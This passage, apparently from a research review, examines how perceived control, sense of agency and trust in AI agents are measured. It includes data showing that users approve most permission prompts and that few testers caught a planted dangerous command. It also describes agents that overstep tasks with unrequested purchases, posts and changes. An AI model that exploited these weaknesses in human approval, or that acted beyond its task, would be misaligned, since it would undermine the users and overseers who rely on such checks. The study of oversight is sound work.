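Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more in control when an agent sought approval only for sensitive messages. Participants were rating control over their information, which is different from being able to direct or stop the agent. The share who felt in control was highest, at 86%, in two groups that approved every message and whose agents could not access anything participants had marked as private. It was lowest, at 42%, when an agent with full access to their information sent messages by itself. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, has the same limitation because it took its control items from a scale about the collection and use of personal data.

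Even within one study, a score's name can be a poor description of its items. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, the sense-of-agency score includes "I understood why the system recommended this content", which is about transparency. The perceived-control score includes an item on whether changes in the content matched the user's expectations, which is about predictability.

Pochampally and colleagues wrote their own items because they found no instrument for measuring people's reactions to a single action by an agent. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. This measures how much control people want rather than how much they believe they have. A user may want the agent to ask because she feels powerless or because she is used to being in charge.

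If perceived control is the belief that one can direct, correct or stop an agent, a questionnaire needs at least one item on each of the three. For example, a tenant whose agent emailed her landlord before she could stop it can still tell the agent what to do and send the landlord a second email. If the questionnaire has only a single item about "feeling in control", she has to decide how to combine the three into one answer.

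### Can people tell control apart from other feelings?

Ratings of control differ from ratings of satisfaction. In *Verification Without Distrust*, the two correlated at only 0.32 among 153 chatbot users.

Perceived control is harder to separate from the sense of agency than from the sense of ownership. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* reports that ratings of control and agency correlated at 0.83 across 148 pairs of ratings, while control and ownership correlated at 0.68. The study was very small, and its comparison of individual participants included only eight people.

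*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) also measured the sense of agency and the sense of control separately. Participants replied to emails without AI, by prompting an AI, or by answering questions from an AI. Both measures were lowest with the question-based tool. Judging by the reported statistics, only 12 people took part.

These results don't show that agency and control are the same. In most tasks, the person who does more of the work also has more power to change it, so the two ratings will rise and fall together. People may also repeat their previous answer when two similar questions appear on one form. A better test would change one without changing the other. For example, an agent could write every word of an email but let the user edit any of it before sending. A user who can tell agency and control apart should report high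 control and a low sense of agency.

### The illusion of control

Ratings of control can also be wrong. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for people's tendency to expect more success in games of chance than the odds justify, especially when the game resembles a game of skill. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted far more money to give it up than people who had been assigned one.

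In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), participants similarly said that the features of a spreadsheet agent's "plan mode" gave them a sense of control over the agent, although they almost never used those features. The agent's output was much the same with and without the mode.

A person's feeling of control may be accurate even if she never uses the control she has. A driver who never touches the emergency brake still has some control if the brake works. A rating alone can't show whether the feeling is illusory, so a researcher has to compare it with actual control, for instance by giving some participants a working stop button and others a button that does nothing. If both groups report the same control, their ratings reflect how the interface looks.

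### Losing autonomy and losing control

In consumer research, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026) developed separate scales for perceived loss of autonomy and perceived loss of personal control in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control in the Age of Autonomous Technologies*. Earlier research had often treated the two as one. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025) had found that both perceptions influence whether people accept self-driving cars, using a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) and qualitative research.

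To build the scales, the researchers defined each idea and developed items using several methods and samples. They then surveyed separate groups of people about autonomous driving and autonomous shopping. In two invented examples, "The agent makes choices that I would want to make myself" is about autonomy, and "If the agent made a mistake, I could do nothing about it" is about control. Autonomy and control are related, and in *Choice freedom*, Botti treats both as consequences of being free to choose.

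Loss of autonomy mattered more for shopping, and loss of personal control mattered more for driving. Chen and colleagues explain this by what people want from each task, classing shopping as "meaning-oriented" and driving as "utility-oriented". Someone who chooses a present for her sister expresses her taste and her knowledge of her sister, and she loses the chance to do so if an agent chooses it, however good the present is. A commuter mostly wants to arrive safely, so she may not mind who picks the route if she can still brake.

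This explanation is plausible, but control could also matter more in a car simply because a crash is dangerous and, unlike most purchases, can't be undone. Testing a dull, harmless task, such as reordering printer paper, would help. If the explanation is right, loss of autonomy should matter little there too.

A general-purpose agent does both kinds of task, sometimes within minutes of each other. The tenant may resent an agent that writes a condolence letter for her, even if she approves every line, but happily let it renew her insurance as long as she can cancel. A single score for "control" would hide this difference. But scales of perceived loss compare using the agent with doing the task oneself, so they are less suitable for people who have never done the task than for people who used to do it.

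*The measurement of perceived shared agency in customer–artificial intelligence interactions* (Voyer, Sangle-Ferriere and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that people and AI share a task. In an earlier conference paper, *Cooperation or Competition* (2023), the same researchers described customers as being in "competitive collaboration" with AI, because the two share decisions and resources as well as the work. They developed their scale in several phases and tested it in surveys and experiments. People who reported more shared agency were more willing to use and buy AI-powered services. The strength of this link depended on how much people thought the AI contributed to the task, but not on how much control they thought the AI had.

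Shared agency is therefore a poor substitute for perceived control. The tenant could feel that she and her agent handled the boiler together, because she supplied the lease and it wrote the email, without believing she could have stopped the agent.

### General scales and stable traits

Older instruments measure control in ways that have little to do with a particular machine. Perceived behavioural control, from Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, is a person's belief about how easy or hard it would be to do something. *Consumer engagement with self-driving cars* tests it as one influence on people's engagement with such cars. The belief is about the user's own behaviour, so a person may be confident that she can use a self-driving car and still feel unable to influence what it does on the road. The belief can also change, and someone who struggles with an agent's settings and then works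 them out could reasonably change her answer within a session.

Locus of control, a concept from the psychologist Julian Rotter, is a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions or on outside forces. It is a trait, so an hour with an email agent should not change it.

The Sense of Agency Scale is also meant to measure something stable. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, wrote 36 statements about people's general experience of their own actions, tested them on 236 students in Israel, and kept 13. People rate each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The statements formed two groups:

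- Positive agency, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "I am the author of my actions."
- Negative agency, such as "My actions just happen without my intention" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary."

The scale's two factors, positive and negative agency, correlated at only −0.39, so feeling like the author of one's actions is not simply the opposite of feeling like a puppet. In a second sample of 408 people, the belief that outside forces control what happens (an external locus of control) correlated at −0.35 with positive agency and 0.33 with negative agency. Tapal and colleagues take these modest correlations as evidence that the scale measures something different from locus of control. For example, a person can feel that she decides what she does while believing that the results depend on luck.

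Two months after the first test, 91 of the students answered again. Their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency, so the students ranked in roughly the same order both times. The average could still have changed, because the correlation would be the same if everyone gained a point. But the statements are about a person's life in general, so there is little reason to expect the answers to change in a session.

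Yet scores on this scale varied widely in *SoftNash* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated forces that guide a person's movements. Participants tried eight modes and completed the scale for each. The average score was 2.05 with the most rigid guidance and 6.37 with none. A person's general belief in their own agency would not change by four points between trials, so participants must have been rating the mode they had just used. Cronbach's alpha was 0.988, far above the reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.80 that Tapal and colleagues found for the two subscales (using a related statistic, omega). Large differences between the modes probably explain much of this gap, since they would move all the answers together.

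Using the scale this way is reasonable if researchers make clear that the statements refer to the task. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, instead used a six-item questionnaire inspired by the scale. Scores from such versions cannot be compared with scores from the original, and the original's stability over two months is not evidence that these versions are stable.

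Trait scales are still useful for comparing people. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with general statements such as "I control things by managing my affairs properly", and took the answers into account when comparing agents. People with higher scores had fewer privacy concerns but did not trust the agent significantly more. Researchers can measure such a trait once, before the session, and use it to explain why two people react differently to the same agent.

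### Measuring agency by judging time

Explicit measures of the sense of agency are direct ratings, but asking people about agency can be awkward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* entry points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it. The question is natural for the user of an AI agent, but her answer may reflect what she thinks she ought to be responsible for. Psychologists therefore also use implicit measures, which infer the sense of agency from a judgement about something else.

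The best-known implicit measure is intentional binding, which the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and two colleagues introduced in 2002. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A person presses a key whenever she chooses.
2. After a short delay, she hears a tone.
3. She judges how long the delay was, for example by giving a number or by holding down a key for the same length of time.
4. The experimenter compares her judgement with a baseline in which she didn't cause the tone.

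People tend to judge the delay between an action and a tone as shorter when they caused the tone deliberately. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger implicit sense of agency.

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used a version of this method. Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. A tone sounded at the key press, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds (ms) later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. In the baseline, they only watched a circle that stopped by itself, with the same tone and change of colour.

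Le and colleagues divided each reproduced delay by the real one. The average ratio was 1.10 in the baseline and 0.98 when participants stopped the circle alone. For a delay of 800 ms, these ratios give:

- Baseline: 1.10 × 800 = 880 ms
- Acting alone: 0.98 × 800 = 784 ms
- Binding: 880 − 784 = 96 ms

The baseline is essential because people are bad at judging short delays. Across all conditions, participants reproduced 600 ms as 740 ms on average and 1,000 ms as 820 ms. Without a baseline, the longer delay would appear to show binding and the shorter one would appear to show its opposite.

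The main objection is that binding may depend on causation and have little to do with agency. Le and colleagues cite experiments that found binding between causes and effects without any intentional action, and one in which it was about as strong for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones. Another study found the opposite, so the question is still open. Defenders say that binding is a valid measure of agency if the comparison holds causation constant. The comparison behind the 96 ms above doesn't, because participants caused the circle to stop in one case and only watched in the other. A machine that pushed the participant's finger onto the key would give a fairer baseline, since she would cause the effect without intending to.

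### When the two kinds of measure disagree

Le and colleagues also had participants work with "Bobby", a computer program with a smiling avatar that could stop the circle too. Bobby was set to respond on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was close to its maximum size. After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis covers only trials in which the participant stopped the circle. In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

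| Condition | Reproduced delay (for 800 ms) | Binding | Rated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 880 ms | None (baseline) | 32 |
| Acting alone | 784 ms | 96 ms | 69 |
| Acting with Bobby | 728 ms | 152 ms | 63 |

Participants felt less in control with Bobby, but binding was stronger. A circle that people could only watch still received an average rating of 32, either because some of them felt a control they didn't have or because they were reluctant to use the bottom of the scale.

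The evidence that ratings fell is much stronger than the evidence that binding rose. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none, and Le and colleagues treat values above 3 as support for a difference. For binding, it was 2.31 in the first experiment and only 3 when they combined it with a second experiment of 102 people. For the ratings, it was 7.52 in the first experiment and over 1,000 in the two combined. The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* also reports lower control ratings with a partner, whether participants believed the partner was a human, a robot or a computer.

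The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. Rated control was 72 alone, 70 with Bobby watching and 62 with Bobby able to act, so Bobby's ability to act, rather than his mere presence, reduced the feeling of control. Le and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about binding, but their data support it less well because the average ratios were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.84, and the last two did not differ significantly.

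Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect a conscious judgement about responsibility, which people divide with a partner who could have acted. Binding may reflect a more automatic link between one's own action and its effect. It could get stronger with a partner because the participant can then choose between acting and leaving the job to Bobby. Le and colleagues had not predicted whether binding would strengthen or weaken, so this explanation still needs to be tested separately. Automation does not always strengthen binding. Tapal and colleagues describe an aircraft navigation task in which binding varied with how much manual control people believed they had.

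In Le and colleagues' study, having an artificial partner lowered ratings of control but increased binding, so either measure alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about the sense of agency from the other. A study with one measure should therefore report a change in rated control or in binding, not in "agency" as a whole. One measure can also change when the other doesn't, so a lack of effect on one is weak evidence about the other.

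For most questions about AI agents, ratings are the more relevant measure because they are closer to the user's belief that she can direct or stop the agent, and that belief may affect whether she tries. Binding requires an action and an effect about a second apart, so it could work for a click on an approval prompt but not for an email that an agent sends twenty minutes after an instruction. *Preserving Sense of Agency* also cites doubts about whether implicit measures predict outcomes for users. However, Applebaum, Netzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Body Knows Better* that ratings reflect automatic processing of movement and sensation as well as conscious judgement.

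Ratings also usually come after the task, so they miss changes during it. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) propose recording brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) instead. They reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that enhance human abilities, and found a lack of objective measures. They then analysed recordings from 27 people who played a card game involving risk, with and without what they believed was AI help. Brain activity in the alpha and low beta frequency bands differed between the conditions. But people who think an AI is helping may also concentrate less or take more risks, so the difference isn't necessarily a sign of agency.

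### Whose agency is it?

In robotics, "perceived agency" usually means the agency people attribute to the machine. The HRI Scale Database lists a Perceived Agency Scale, on which people rate whether an entity "has goals" or "acts with purpose". The database's reviewers judged that this scale meets all 13 of their criteria, while neither the TIAS nor the TiA meets them all. A researcher who wants a well-tested measure of users' own sense of agency could easily choose it by mistake.

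"Perceived autonomy" is just as ambiguous. *Toward RAPS* (2024) uses it for how autonomous a robot seems, and *SHRIMP* (2026) for how much control users feel they have over a robot's plan. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), people rated whether a virtual character seemed to be controlled by a computer program or a real human, while *SoftNash* uses "perceived agency" for users' sense of their own agency. A review that pooled these studies by the name of the measure would average people's judgments of machines with their feelings of being in control themselves.

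## What can be learned about trust from what users do?

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, and companies can do so across huge numbers of sessions without asking users any questions. But people accept advice and approve actions for many reasons besides trust. The most useful measures therefore count good and bad decisions separately, which requires knowing which advice was wrong or which actions were dangerous. For agents, the easiest figure for companies to collect is the share of approval prompts that users accept, but it doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

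### Measures for advice

Most experiments on advice have two steps. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and may then change her own. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is high whenever people and the AI think alike, even if nobody took any advice. The switch rate avoids this by leaving out the cases where they agreed from the start:

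switch rate = answers changed to match the AI / answers that at first differed from the AI's

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the tenant guesses that a boiler part costs £100, the AI estimates £200, and she settles on £160. Her weight of advice is 60 / 100, or 0.6. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it completely would give 1.

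The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, researchers dropped 16 such trials. People also occasionally overshoot the advice, which gives a value above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that this happened in about 6% of cases in earlier research, and follows the common practice of counting these values as 1.

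According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report an average weight on advice of about 0.3. This could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 30% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it, so researchers should look at the whole distribution. People do give more weight to advice they think is better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was low-quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

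### Counting good and bad acceptance apart

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced in 2023, that depend on whether the AI's advice was right, unlike the switch rate and the weight of advice. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance covers the reverse.

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / all cases where only the AI was right

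relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where only the person was right

In an invented example, two people answer yes-or-no questions and each disagrees with the AI 40 times. The AI is right in 30 of those cases.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: switched to its answer | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| AI wrong: kept own answer | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Switch rate | 75% | 75% |
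| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both people switched 30 times, but the second switched only when she should have. The first gave up six correct answers.

An older approach counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance, even when the person made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The newer measures leave those cases out, so they are better evidence of the AI's influence. However, they require a first answer from the user and a correct answer to compare it with.

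When people use agents, researchers often have neither the user's own first answer nor a correct answer to compare with the final one. The tenant had not drafted an email before her agent wrote one, and there is no single correct email to a landlord. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people summarise an article and plan a trip, among other tasks, with a chatbot that gave false information and defended it if challenged. For those two tasks, they measured over-reliance as the share of the planted errors (11 in the summary, 20 in the trip) that remained in the person's final work.

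### Measures for agents

For an agent that acts, researchers can count what users approve, stop, inspect and allow in advance.

| Measure | Calculation | What can change it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Prompts approved / prompts shown | Fatigue, habit, and how many bad actions the agent proposes |
| Interruption rate | Times the user stops the agent / hours or steps of agent work | Whether the user is watching, and how often the agent goes off course |
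| Checking | Outputs inspected / outputs produced, or time spent inspecting | Skill, deadlines, and how easy the output is to read |
| Standing permissions | Users or sessions with a lasting permission / all users or sessions | Annoyance with prompts, a safe test environment, and the default setting |

The interruption rate is hard to interpret because a user must be paying attention to interrupt at all. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in over a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions are therefore probably ordinary steering, and a user can steer an agent a lot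 because she trusts it with difficult work. (Among users of Claude Code, the more experienced ones interrupt more and also approve automatically more.)

Checking is closer to the opposite of reliance, but computer logs capture it poorly because a person who is reading carefully looks inactive. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of that gap must be the time it took to repair the code, so it overstates the difference in checking. The share of time spent without typing is more informative. It was 62% for people who caught the defect and 43% for those who missed it, while typing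 speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups.

People may also check one thing closely and another hardly at all. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not significantly different. A researcher who measured only code review would call the first group cautious, although an action such as deleting a file can do damage that never shows up in the code.

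### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the user approves 970. She may have caught all 10 dangerous actions or none of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need two rates from the study of detection:

hit rate = dangerous actions rejected / all dangerous actions

false-alarm rate = safe actions rejected / all safe actions

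| | Catches everything | Catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe actions rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3% |

If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, the approval rate follows from the other two:

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate]

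When *p* is 1%, going from catching no unsafe actions to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, so the rate mostly reflects how often users reject safe actions. Calling these rejections "false alarms" is slightly unfair to users, who may reject a harmless command simply because they would do the job another way.

A hit rate alone is also not enough, because a user who rejects every action has a perfect hit rate but makes the agent useless. Users show that they can tell dangerous actions from safe ones only if they reject the dangerous ones at a higher rate.

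Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had adults who didn't work in the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, 11 that the task required and seven that went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one version, 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94.1% of the required ones, so their false-alarm rate was about 6%.

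By the formula above, these people approved about 73% of all actions. If only one action in 100 had overstepped and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94%. Users can therefore have a very high approval rate and still catch most of what an agent does wrong, as long as it rarely does anything wrong.

Hit rates also have a weakness, because someone has to decide which actions count as bad. Yan counted a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight as overstepping, since the task didn't mention one. Of the 34 people, 30 approved the call, and many may simply have been glad of it. Only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call would raise the hit rate to about 68%.

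### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that users of the agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work.

The company takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely. The 39% shows that users are willing to say no, but they may often reject a plan to get a better one, so a rejection is weak evidence of danger. A user who has reviewed a plan carefully also has less reason to study each command that carries it out, so some of the 97% could reflect a sensible division of attention.

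Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans give users much more information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script, and the prompt doesn't show the script's contents. In 31 of the reports, an uninformative prompt contributed to the incident. A user who approves a command she can't interpret may be relying heavily on the agent, but she hasn't judged the command to be safe.

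### The study of 1,053 testers

The 97% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users catch, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose.

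Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The post doesn't give how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. A rough substitute is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about as often, then early in a session they were nearly six times as likely to reject the dangerous command as a harmless one. After 50 prompts they were less than twice as likely, so they were barely telling the two apart. This comparison mixes different people and different work, so the testers' own rejections of harmless prompts would be much better evidence.

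Trust in the agent may explain part of this result. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. But another finding from the survey is hard to explain by trust alone. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

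Developers themselves tend to explain their approvals by habit and fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading each request "exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

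The testers may have been less careful in the test environment because they had no code or data of their own to lose. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, and 82.2% of those surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. A tester could reasonably have approved a command that she would have rejected on her employer's servers. Some testers may also have read the command without understanding what it would do.

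The stakes and the testers' skills presumably stayed much the same throughout a session, so they could explain why the rate was low from the start but not why it fell from 17% to 5%. Fatigue and habit could explain the fall. So could learned trust, because 50 harmless prompts in a row are decent evidence that the next one is harmless too. A short break would help to distinguish fatigue from learned trust, since rest should reduce fatigue without erasing what a tester had learned about the agent.

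The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared or how many testers were in each group. If people who work quickly get through more prompts, the group that saw the command late may have contained more people who never read the prompts.

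Yan's participants caught 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, more than four times the testers' rate. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for actions that overstepped. Detection rates depend heavily on the study's design, so neither figure is a general rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic published its results to justify a product change, in a post where it argues for automatic review over manual approval. The numbers may still be right, and the experiment was large and simple, but the company chose the commands, the setting and the results to report. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has no doubt that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the post's security claims. I think the experiment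 is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly as a safeguard in long sessions, but weak evidence of how much the testers trusted the agent.

### Permission given in advance

A standing permission lets an agent take a certain kind of action without asking each time. It should be better evidence of trust than approval of a single action, because the user accepts actions she hasn't seen yet. Accepting unseen actions is close to the willingness to be vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust.

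Such permissions are common in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without a prompt, and 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Those sessions contain hardly any prompts to approve or reject, so the most permissive users barely count towards the 97%.

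Users may also grant more than they intend. Many of the rules allow any command that starts with "python". An agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, so Anthropic treats such rules as practically the same as allowing every command, even though they appear to permit only one tool. The scope of a permission is therefore a poor guide to how much the user trusts the agent.

People can also grant standing permissions because they are tired of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turn off all prompts and accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. In another version of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules before they had a chance to tire. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for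 16 and "allow" for 10. Tiredness is not the only difference between the two groups, since Yan's participants were not developers and had no experience with the agent. Still, it would be worth asking the same people for their rules before their first prompt and again after their hundredth.

### What the default setting does to the numbers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and some others who had chosen a different default were asked once whether to switch. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

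Changing a default can change what many users do without changing their attitudes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 150 want automatic review, 100 want to approve actions themselves, and 750 never open the settings. Switching the default from manual approval to automatic review raises the share using automatic review from 15% to 90%. That increase could be mistaken for a rise in trust, although nobody feels differently. The 750 may not know that the setting exists, or may assume that the company chose well, which is trust in the company more than in the agent.

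The change also means that approval rates from before and after August can't be compared directly. Auto mode lets safe actions go ahead, blocks risky ones, and prompts the user mainly when Claude can't find another way. A much larger share of the remaining prompts should therefore be for risky actions. Even with no change in trust, people with the hit and false-alarm rates of Yan's participants would approve about 94% of prompts if 1% of the actions overstepped, but only about 78% if 30% did.

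Most users who still approve actions by hand after the change also went to some trouble to keep doing so, and they are probably more careful than average. Their hit rate could be well above that of manual users a year earlier even if no individual had become better at spotting danger.

Choices that go against a default are more informative. A user who switched to auto mode before August, or switched away from it afterwards, has expressed a preference, and so has anyone who answered the one-time question. To find out how many people have no firm preference, a company could assign the default to new users at random. In the invented example, 15% would choose automatic review if they had to opt in, and 90% would keep it if they had to opt out. The 75-point difference is the share of users whose setting is no evidence of how much they trust the agent.

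## Do people act on the trust they report?

People who report more trust in an automated system rely on it only slightly more than people who report less. In one review, the average correlation was about 0.15. The link looks stronger when researchers follow the same person from moment to moment, but the study that best isolates this effect asked people what they would do next time rather than observing what they did. A weak link can also be reasonable, because a sensible person also considers how serious a mistake would be and how long it takes to check.

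### Two correlations that can disagree

Stated trust could predict what people do next in two ways. People who trust an agent more than others do might rely on it more, and any one person might rely on it more when she trusts it more than usual.

In an invented example, three tenants use the same email agent for three weeks. Each Monday they rate their trust in it from 0 to 10, and the agent logs the share of its drafts that each tenant sends unread that week.

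| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trust 3, 60% unread | Trust 4, 70% | Trust 5, 80% | Trust 4, 70% |
| Ben | Trust 5, 40% unread | Trust 6, 50% | Trust 7, 60% | Trust 6, 50% |
| Cleo | Trust 7, 20% unread | Trust 8, 30% | Trust 9, 40% | Trust 8, 30% |

For each tenant, the share of drafts left unread rises by ten percentage points with each additional point of trust, so the correlation within each person is 1. Across the three tenants' averages, the correlation is −1, because the tenants who trust more leave fewer drafts unread. Ana has two jobs and no time to read drafts, while Cleo is retired and enjoys reading them. Pooling all nine pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −0.6, which doesn't describe any of the three tenants.

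Trust and reliance can also be correlated across people but not within each person, if more trusting people rely more in general but the small changes in each person's ratings are noise. People also use rating scales differently. If Ana's 5 means the same as Cleo's 7, the correlation across people will be misleading even though the correlation within each person is fine.

### Across people, the link is weak

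Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and observed reliance, meaning whether people switched the automation on or followed its advice. The correlations averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in reliance. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The dissertation's discussion gives the average as 0.13, and weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives about 0.16.

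Small samples explain the extreme correlations, since the 0.71 came from six people and the −0.23 from 18. But two larger samples also gave correlations of −0.22 (98 people) and 0.44 (120 people), a bigger difference than chance would easily produce. The link between trust and reliance therefore probably depends on the situation, and 0.15 is an average over very different situations. That average may also be slightly too high, because one article reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one.

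*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, it found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. More reliable automation therefore raises both averages, which may be why researchers so often treat trust and reliance as one thing. But the people whose trust rose most aren't necessarily the ones who relied more.

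Patton suggests that monitoring might reveal trust better than reliance does, because people who trusted a system more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31). That average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people. It excludes a study in which people had to click to see more information, and those who trusted more clicked more. Including that study weakens the average to −0.14.

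Studies of AI advice give somewhat higher figures. In the health-advice study by Kopka and colleagues, trust correlated with taking the advice at 0.24 or 0.35, depending on the questionnaire. The kind of trust may also matter, since in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance but emotional trust did not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, but it reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within the groups that saw different explanations. Both can be true only if the groups differed a lot, so the overall figure doesn't reliably predict individual behavior.

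### Seventeen aviators and four tasks

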